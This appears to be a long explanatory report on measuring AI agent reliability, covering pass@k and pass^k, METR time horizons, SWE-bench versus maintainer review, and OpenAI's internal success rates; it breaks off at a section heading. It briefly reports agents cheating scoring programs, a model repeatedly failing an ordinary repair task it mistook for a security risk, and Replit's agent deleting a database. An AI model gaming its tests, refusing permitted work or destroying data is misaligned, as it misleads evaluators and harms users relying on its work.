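| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

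The studio that builds fifty booking pages a year should look at the last column. An agent that gets 99% of pages right sounds dependable, but there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the fifty is faulty. For a 95% chance of a year without a faulty page, the agent has to get about 99.9% of them right. (The fifty pages are different tasks, but the arithmetic is the same if the agent has an equal and independent chance on each.)

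pass@k is the better measure when somebody can recognise a success cheaply, as the bicycle shop's owner can with logos. For work that is hard to check, such as her booking page, pass^k is closer to what a buyer needs to know.

To score a whole benchmark, researchers calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results. They can't put the overall success rate into the formulas, because that would assume every task is equally hard. An agent that always succeeds on the same half of its tasks has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task has the same overall success rate, but its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%.

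Nobody knows the true *p* for a task, so researchers estimate both measures from repeated runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, the usual estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For example, five runs form ten pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, six pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

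### Claude Fable 5.1 on Rails tasks

A test from September 2026 shows how the three measures can differ for a very good agent. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested 17 models on 21 small programming tasks that use Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. Each model attempted every task three times, and hidden checks decided whether each attempt succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of its 63 runs and tied for first with Claude Opus 5.

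Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once and failed the other all three times, which accounts for three of its five failures. The remaining two failures were on either one task or two, so the number of tasks it passed all three times is either 19 or 18.

| Measure | Fable 5.1 | Expected if every run had an independent 92% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 92% | 92% |
| pass@3 | 95% (20 tasks) | Almost 100% (21 tasks) |
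| pass^3 | 86% or 90% (18 or 19 tasks) | 78% (about 16 tasks) |

Fable 5.1 was more consistent than its average alone suggests, because most of its failures were on one task, which Opus 5 also failed. Someone who knew this could avoid giving either model that kind of work. On the other 20 tasks, Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 60 runs, or 97%.

The older Claude Fable 5 had a similar weakness. It failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security test report, apparently because it mistook an ordinary repair job for a security risk. It passed 57 of its 60 other runs. Fable 5.1 read the same report and fixed every problem in it. One cause produced half of Fable 5's six failures, and removing it improved reliability more than a small improvement on every task would have.

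The test is too small to separate models with similar scores. If the 63 runs were independent, 58 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 83% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger, because three runs of the same task often turn out the same way. Fable 5.1 completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs, and Kryukov and Petrov think its lower official score was bad luck. A gap of one run, like the one between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, is no reason to prefer either model. Price and speed are better grounds for choosing. All 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $146 with Fable 5.

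### Why an average of 50% rarely means a coin flip

METR found an even sharper split in the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

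METR normally runs an agent at least six times on each task. GPT-5 passed six runs out of six on a third of these tasks. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each run, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of them.

This makes a second attempt much less valuable than you would expect from the average success rate. Suppose that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Then a second attempt at a task has an 83% chance of success if the first succeeded, but only a 17% chance if the first failed. A studio that reran every failed job would waste most of the extra runs. It would usually do better to give those jobs to a person or a different model.

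Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If success had depended only on the task's length, and each run had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. So how hard a task is for a particular model depends on much besides its length. Similarly, in the Remote Labor Index, a project's length had little to do with whether an agent could finish it.

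### How METR builds a time horizon

A time horizon summarizes an agent's results on many tasks as one length of time. METR's 50% horizon is how long a human would take to do tasks at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR calculates it in five steps.

1. It collects tasks. The suite that METR used in early 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. A program scores each result.
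2. It finds out how long each task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.
3. It runs the agent several times on every task and records each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.
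4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

A March 2026 note from METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The horizon for any other success rate *P* follows from the same two numbers:

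*t* = *h* × (1/*P* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is one quarter. METR therefore derives the 50% and 80% horizons from a single curve rather than measuring them separately. If the curve has the wrong shape, at least one of them will be wrong.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person 12 hours.

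### Current horizons

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low.

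Soon afterwards, the models became too good for the tasks. When METR put Claude Mythos Preview on its chart in May 2026, it added a warning that its suite, which had too few long tasks, couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published new measurements on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that need judgment. It says time horizons are doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. The four-month figure probably describes the recent pace, since Cotra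 puts the average from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR's human times were all double what they should be, every model's horizon would be doubled too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

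#### How uncertain is 12 hours?

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. It was this wide mainly because only a handful of tasks are long enough to test such a model. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from four long research tasks that suited Opus 4.6 particularly well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, which would have been the most likely way for them to inflate the score.

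The human times are also rough. METR estimates that one person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an expert's guess within a factor of four. Many of the tasks that seem longest probably do so because their estimates happened to come out too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% drop. On the other hand, METR's times leave out people who tried a task and failed, and who might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler found that counting their attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections could roughly cancel out, so there is no good reason to think that 12 hours is either much too high or much too low.

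### Why nobody can read off the 99% horizon

A success rate of 50% is too low for most paid work that is hard to check, and even at 80%, one job in five goes wrong. The studio would like to know how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 99% of the time, but the answer METR's formula gives is nearly meaningless.

METR's first figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. These two points imply a *β* of about 0.53, which gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds and, taken literally, would mean people should trust Opus 4.6 with almost nothing.

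The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler model in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then falls the way a radioactive substance decays. If the agent succeeds half the time on a 14.5-hour task, it succeeds a quarter of the time on a 29-hour task, because it has to survive two 14.5-hour stretches in a row. The chance of success is

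*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This model needs only the 50% horizon. The two curves agree there and then separate:

| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds | 13 minutes |

These figures are only an illustration. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to just under 12 hours, and it doesn't publish a 99% horizon for any model. But the same 50% result gives two 99% horizons that differ by a factor of almost 90. The difference comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from any test of the model at that level.

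Neither curve is very reliable at 99%. Assuming a constant failure rate gives an 80% horizon more than four times as long as METR's curve does, and METR's curve is based on results across the whole range of tasks. The longer estimate is probably too optimistic. One reason may be that tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. If a model always fails a third of the tasks at some length, its risk of failure is not small and steady across all of them.

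The logistic curve has the opposite problem. It predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower everywhere. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly better record *lowered* the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours. A 99% horizon of nine seconds therefore depends heavily on a few strange failures, some of which may come from faulty tasks.

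Other data also suggest that the choice of curve matters most at the extremes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of roughly the same size, so either is enough for judging which model is better.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require many more short tasks. METR says these are hard to design and hard to time people on, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 1% of tasks, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. METR also cites research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. METR expects that horizons at high success rates are growing about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. This is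 plausible, but the studio would still have no starting point from which to project the growth.

### Do equal jumps in horizon mean equal progress?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 by fitting a flexible curve to the data instead. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises.

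A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's version also predicted results better on groups of tasks they had held back, which is a good reason to prefer it. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Those models are old now, so the correction mostly changes the earlier part of the chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting anything into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's chart almost exactly, so the chart seems to rank models well even where its hours and minutes are misleading.

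The finding matters more for the long tasks that METR has since added. Somewhere beyond 30 hours there may be another flat stretch, where a small gain in ability would look like an enormous jump in horizon, or a steep stretch, where real progress would hardly show, and nobody can tell from the shorter tasks. Human time predicts difficulty well for METR's existing tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found a much weaker link for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. An illustrator or video editor therefore shouldn't expect a software horizon to apply to their work.

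### How many runs it takes to support 99%

A buyer with one narrow type of job can count failures instead of using a curve. The studio, for example, could run the agent on many booking pages, but it would need more runs than most people expect.

Suppose the agent really fails 1% of the time. The chance that 300 independent runs in a row all succeed is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the studio sees 300 successes and no failures, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same reasoning gives the number of flawless runs for other targets:

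| To support a failure rate below | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. After 100 flawless runs, the rate could still be as high as 3%. With one failure, the studio would need more runs, about 475 in total, to support a rate below 1%. Even if Fable 5.1 had passed all 63 of its Rails runs, that would have shown only that its failure rate was likely below about 5%.

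Checking the runs can cost much more than running them. At Fable 5.1's price in the Rails test, 300 runs would cost about $360, and hidden checks score each Rails attempt automatically. If the studio has to pay a programmer $50 to examine each booking page, 300 checks would cost $15,000. It could instead record the results of the checks it already pays for, but at fifty pages a year, collecting 300 results would take six years. The studio would have changed models several times by then, and results from an old model are weak evidence about a new one.

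The runs also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't independent evidence about other tasks. If the studio tests 100 briefs three times each and the agent always does the same thing with a given brief, the 300 runs provide no more information than 100 would. Running a single brief 300 times would show how dependably the agent handles that brief, but not how it would handle a different one, such as a brief for a hair salon with two chairs. To estimate how often the agent will fail on next year's clients, the studio should test as many different briefs as it can and choose ones that resemble its real work.

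### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

pass^k is a stricter measure than the average, but it still mixes two things. A low score can mean that an agent succeeds unpredictably, or that it never succeeds on certain tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure their four parts of reliability separately, and keep them apart from the average success rate. The studio could test each one on its booking pages:

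| Part of reliability | What the studio could do | A problem that the average would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Give the agent the same brief ten times | The page works on Monday's run but not on Tuesday's |
| Robustness | Reword the brief without changing its meaning | The agent fails when a client writes "slots" instead of "appointments" |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is, then check the page | It is just as confident about faulty pages as about good ones |
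| Safety | Record how much damage each failure does | Most failures are harmless, but one deletes a client's bookings |

Fable 5 failed the Rails task that resembled a security report every time, so its results were perfectly consistent. The failure was a robustness problem if plainer wording would have fixed it, and a capability problem otherwise. The average, pass@3 and pass^3 would be the same either way, but a developer would need to know which problem it was before trying to fix it, and so would a buyer who wanted to work around it.

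Predictability, which includes calibration, can make up for a lack of consistency. If an agent gets 20% of pages wrong but flags nearly all of them, the studio can send only the flagged pages to a programmer. An agent that gets 10% wrong without flagging any would rank higher on a leaderboard but cost more to use, because the programmer would have to check every page.

Separate measures require more runs. Testing the 21 Rails tasks in five wordings, three times each, would take 315 runs per model instead of 63. Separate measures also make it harder to say which agent is best. But a buyer doesn't need an overall winner, since different work depends on different parts of reliability. Someone choosing logos can put up with an inconsistent agent, while a company that lets an agent change a live database should care most about how bad the agent's worst failure could be.

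Safety is also the hardest of the four to establish by testing. If an agent destroys a client's data once in every 1,000 jobs, there is a 74% chance that it won't do so in 300 test runs. The studio can more easily keep the agent away from live data, as Replit did after its agent deleted a database, and then it doesn't have to know exactly how rare the mistake is.

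## From benchmark scores to results at work

A success rate depends on who judges the work. In a benchmark this is usually a program, while at work it is a colleague or client who has to use the result. Researchers have studied one kind of task, changing an existing program, in three settings: on a benchmark, with the people who maintain the software, and in the daily work of an AI company. Agents succeed much less often outside the benchmark, and their abilities explain only part of the difference.

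### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

Researchers at Princeton University introduced the coding test SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks come from real bug reports and requests in open-source projects, which made it more convincing than earlier tests built from artificial puzzles. The reports varied in quality, so OpenAI backed a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks called SWE-bench Verified. This version became the preferred way to report a new model's coding ability, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI-assisted programming.

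For each task, a model receives the report and the project's code from before the maintainers fixed the problem. The model writes a patch, which the benchmark applies before running two sets of tests, as Epoch AI explains. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests already pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch. If the bicycle shop's booking page were a task, the first set might make two bookings at the same moment, and the second might check that a customer can still change a booking. A patch that passes both sets succeeds, even if it is twice as long as necessary or repeats code from elsewhere in the project.

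The best models of early 2025 solved 40% to 52% of the tasks, according to METR (2026). The 39 agents whose patches Shen and colleagues later examined averaged about 74%, assuming each attempted all 500 tasks. Scores near the top of the scale are much less informative, because Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, are flawed. If one model scores 91% and another 89%, they differ by only ten tasks, so the flawed ones could easily determine which ranks higher.

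OpenAI points out that the benchmark's tests, which come from open-source projects, can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every correct solution. The original fixes are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Tessl reports that OpenAI has since moved away from the benchmark. A high score still distinguishes a good coding model from a poor one, but it doesn't show which of the top models is best.

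### What maintainers would have accepted

Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and they look beyond test results because they have to maintain the code for years. METR asked four maintainers to review AI patches as they would any other submission, without telling them which patches came from AI. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning toolkit), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). Together they reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

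The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so good human code doesn't always pass a second review either. METR therefore expresses the AI results as a share of that 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Shen and colleagues' stronger tests rejected 18.6% of passing patches from a different group of agents, so better tests alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

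The maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, had bugs of their own or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed review about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse at this than the Claude models.

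The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study doesn't show how many patches from today's models maintainers would reject. The agents were also at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a programmer can revise work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems. However, METR also made approval easier by asking the maintainers to overlook the absence of tests that a project would normally expect. Only four people reviewed the patches, though the gap appeared in all three projects.

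METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes based on the benchmark's tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths. METR is confident only that the tests make the horizon look much longer.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The benchmark score rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, but the difference was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

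### What OpenAI's researchers get from agents

SWE-bench tasks are old problems with known answers, but OpenAI has also measured how often agents succeed on the work its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results, which the company published in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

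Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means watching a model in training and noticing when something goes wrong. They succeeded without help on 25% of tasks that involved code for running finished models and serving them to users. The other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after somebody stepped in, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in saying that agents fail 75% of the time.

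#### How OpenAI estimated success

Nobody did these tasks both with an agent and by hand, so OpenAI had to estimate how long they would have taken a person. According to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and groups with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated its method for the November comparison.

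Leaving out uncertain outcomes is sensible, but it probably skews the results towards work that is easy to check, such as a script that can simply be run. It may take months to find out whether a proposal for a new experiment is good. An AI classifier can also rate work too highly, as the automated judge did for the Remote Labor Index.

Errors in the estimated human times matter too. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 finished changes to OpenAI's public Codex code. Those estimates could miss the hours a person would have spent on ideas that didn't work. If OpenAI's estimates are too low for a similar reason, some of its two-to-four-hour tasks are longer and harder than they appear.

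#### A changing mix of tasks

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due to better agents alone. Suppose researchers delegate only the two kinds of task above, and agents never get better at either. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise monitoring's share to 50%, the overall rate rises to 52%.

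The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks, since OpenAI found that Codex users in general have moved to longer and harder ones. If researchers did the same within each time band, the figures understate how much the agents improved. It's impossible to tell which effect was larger without results on the same tasks in both months.

#### Useful but not dependable

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with agents failing most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, because the goal allows for human direction. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

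The researchers still value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers can benefit from an unreliable assistant more than most people because they can recognise a bad result, then correct it or start again. The owner of the bicycle shop can't do that with her booking page. On long tasks, then, OpenAI's data show that agents help a great deal but finish much less work alone.

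### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

These results are much worse than benchmark time horizons would lead you to expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimated how long a task can be for agents to still succeed 80% of the time inside two companies. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google, the latter based on the model card (a technical description) for Gemini 4 Argon. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

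Naam also gives larger ratios. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman, implies horizons more than 110 times longer than either company's. The best model available on September 1 had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, 177 times Google's figure. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest test of the benchmarks because they compare figures for the same models.

OpenAI's two published success rates are enough to check the 16 minutes. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two time bands (their geometric midpoints) and put the rates into METR's formula for the curve. The results are:

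| Horizon from OpenAI's two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's. However, both bands have success rates far below 80%, so the calculation extends the curve to much shorter tasks than either band contains. Small changes in the success rates can therefore change the 80% horizon a lot. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, it would have been 28 minutes. The worse result gives a longer horizon because it makes the curve steeper. OpenAI's success rates on tasks under two hours would be a much better basis for estimating this part of the curve.

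The table gives mixed support to Naam's claim that progress at work is far slower than the forecasts. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict, and the table's March and October figures show the same pattern. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than the four months on METR's updated chart. Changes in the mix of tasks make both growth rates uncertain, but the 50% horizon is more reliable because it lies closer to the data.

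#### Impossible tasks

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison concerns impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable method work or to find a bug that doesn't exist. Benchmarks normally exclude such tasks because they have no right answer to score.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks would pull down the 80% horizon. If one in five of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 57.5% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks and about 44% of the longer feasible ones. The same calculation would then give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. The benchmark estimate would still be about 12 times longer, so impossible tasks can explain a good part of the gap but not most of it, unless they are very common.

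#### The conversion from benchmark scores

Naam's benchmark estimates are METR horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The second objection is that ECI may not be the right measure for this conversion.

The nine-hour estimate is an extrapolation, as is the 16-minute one. In METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 14 times the 80% horizon. If the ratio were similar for newer models, an 80% horizon of nine hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but no task in METR's early 2026 suite took a person more than 30 hours.

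METR's horizons could also be 2.3 times too long, as ErnestScribbler found. If they were, and one in five tasks was also impossible, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to about five. Both corrections shrink the gap, so the true factor is probably larger than five. I think Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of task that agents can reliably finish at work, but much weaker evidence that they overstate it by a factor of 33.

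#### Anthropic's missing data

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little if any Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, a lack of openness Naam calls irresponsible.

Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work led by Claude. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't be turned into a success rate because it doesn't count how often Claude tried and failed.

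METR saw internal evidence from Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. This estimate doesn't show how reliably the models finish a given task.

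Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in the test that Hong and colleagues based on Epoch AI's own work, so it would be surprising if Anthropic's lead were large enough to make the benchmark estimates accurate. Anthropic may have much stronger models that it hasn't released, but only the missing data could show whether they are reliable at work.

### Tasks that need judgment

The programming tasks discussed so far have at least partly objective answers. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

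The second task appears to be Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR (2026) had already used in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. That task is based on a collection of arguments with ratings. Researchers can score this kind of task without a test suite by comparing a model's ratings with those of people.

The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. This matters because reviewers also reject human work. In the maintainer study, they refused 32% of patches that had already been judged good enough to merge, and METR's staff might also reject many of each other's ideas for tests. Still, strict reviewing alone does not easily explain a result of zero.

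Training is a likely reason for the weakness. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. OpenAI's experience fits this explanation. According to its September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents wrote. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", but they also said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

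The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

There is good evidence that AI does worse when people judge the result than when software checks it, but less evidence that the gap is growing. METR's maintainer study tracked both kinds of score over time, but the trend was too weak to be conclusive. Designers and programmers both do some work that software can largely check and some that it can't. In design, for example, exporting a poster in twelve sizes is the first kind of work, and deciding how a new brand should look is the second.

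### Four causes of the gap

Benchmark results and results at work can differ because the judge has stricter standards, the agent lacks information, the request is unclear, or people choose harder tasks. These causes need different remedies. A better model might write cleaner code, but it can't account for a decision that two people made in conversation and never recorded.

Researchers have isolated the effect of stricter standards best. METR's maintainer study kept the patches and tasks the same and changed only the judge, which cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon to about a sixth. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by six would be wrong, because OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer and newer models may write better code. But the study shows that a large gap can appear even when an agent has exactly the same information in both cases.

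Missing context is harder to measure. In an earlier study, METR (2025) gave agents real problems from open-source projects, along with a working setup. METR was confident that the agents could solve these problems without further context, so missing information probably doesn't explain their failures there. At most companies, though, the relevant facts may be in old messages or in somebody's head. Hong and colleagues made agents find the context themselves. Giving half of the agents all the relevant files in advance would show how many points agents lose when they have to find the files.

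An unclear request is a different problem, because the missing information may not exist anywhere yet. If the bicycle shop's owner asks for gift vouchers without saying whether they expire, an agent can't find the answer by searching. At work, a good programmer would ask the owner. The people who selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified tried to remove this kind of ambiguity. If a measure of success without human help counts the owner's answer as an intervention, it may penalize an agent for asking and reward one that guesses correctly.

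Finally, people choose which tasks to delegate, whereas a benchmark's tasks are fixed. A researcher might do easy ten-minute jobs themselves, because explaining them would take nearly as long, and give an agent only the ten-minute jobs that have already gone wrong once. Agents would then look worse at short tasks than they are, which would lower the 80% horizon in particular. OpenAI could test this by giving October's agents the requests its researchers made in March, which would also show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better agents.

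## What has happened to jobs, freelance demand and pay

To measure AI's effect on employment, freelance demand and pay, economists have to estimate what would have happened without it. This is especially hard for programmers, because other changes around the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022 could also have reduced their work. Central banks were raising interest rates, technology companies had just been through a hiring spree, and remote work had made it easier to send programming abroad.

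### Comparing exposed and less exposed work

The usual method, difference-in-differences, measures how demand for work that AI can do changed after a tool's release and compares that with the change in demand for other work over the same period.

Suppose clients post 1,000 illustration jobs a month before an image generator comes out and 700 a month a year later. Over the same year, bookkeeping postings fall 10%, from 1,000 to 900 a month. If illustration postings would also have fallen 10% without the generator, there would have been 900 of them. The generator's estimated effect is therefore a loss of 200 postings a month, or 22% of 900. This comparison removes the effect of a recession that reduces both kinds of work by the same percentage.

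The method can mislead when something other than AI hurts the exposed work more. Companies often borrow money to hire programmers for new products, so high interest rates could hurt programmers more than bookkeepers. Researchers can allow for this by comparing occupations that are about equally sensitive to interest rates. To test for over-hiring, they can exclude technology companies and see whether the pattern remains. To test for offshoring, they can compare jobs that are equally easy to do remotely. They also check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the AI tool was released. If demand for illustration was already falling relative to demand for bookkeeping in 2021, an image generator released in 2022 can't fully explain the gap in 2023.

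AI can also affect the comparison group. If clients save money on illustrations and spend it on more bookkeeping, the gap between illustrators and bookkeepers widens, and the loss to illustrators looks larger than it is.

Researchers also disagree about which work is exposed. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) compared two popular measures, one based on an AI model's ratings of tasks and the other on what people ask Claude to do. Each put roughly a fifth of American employment in its most exposed group, but only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other. Coders' exposure is less in doubt, because both measures put more than 98% of them in the top group.

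### The first freelance studies

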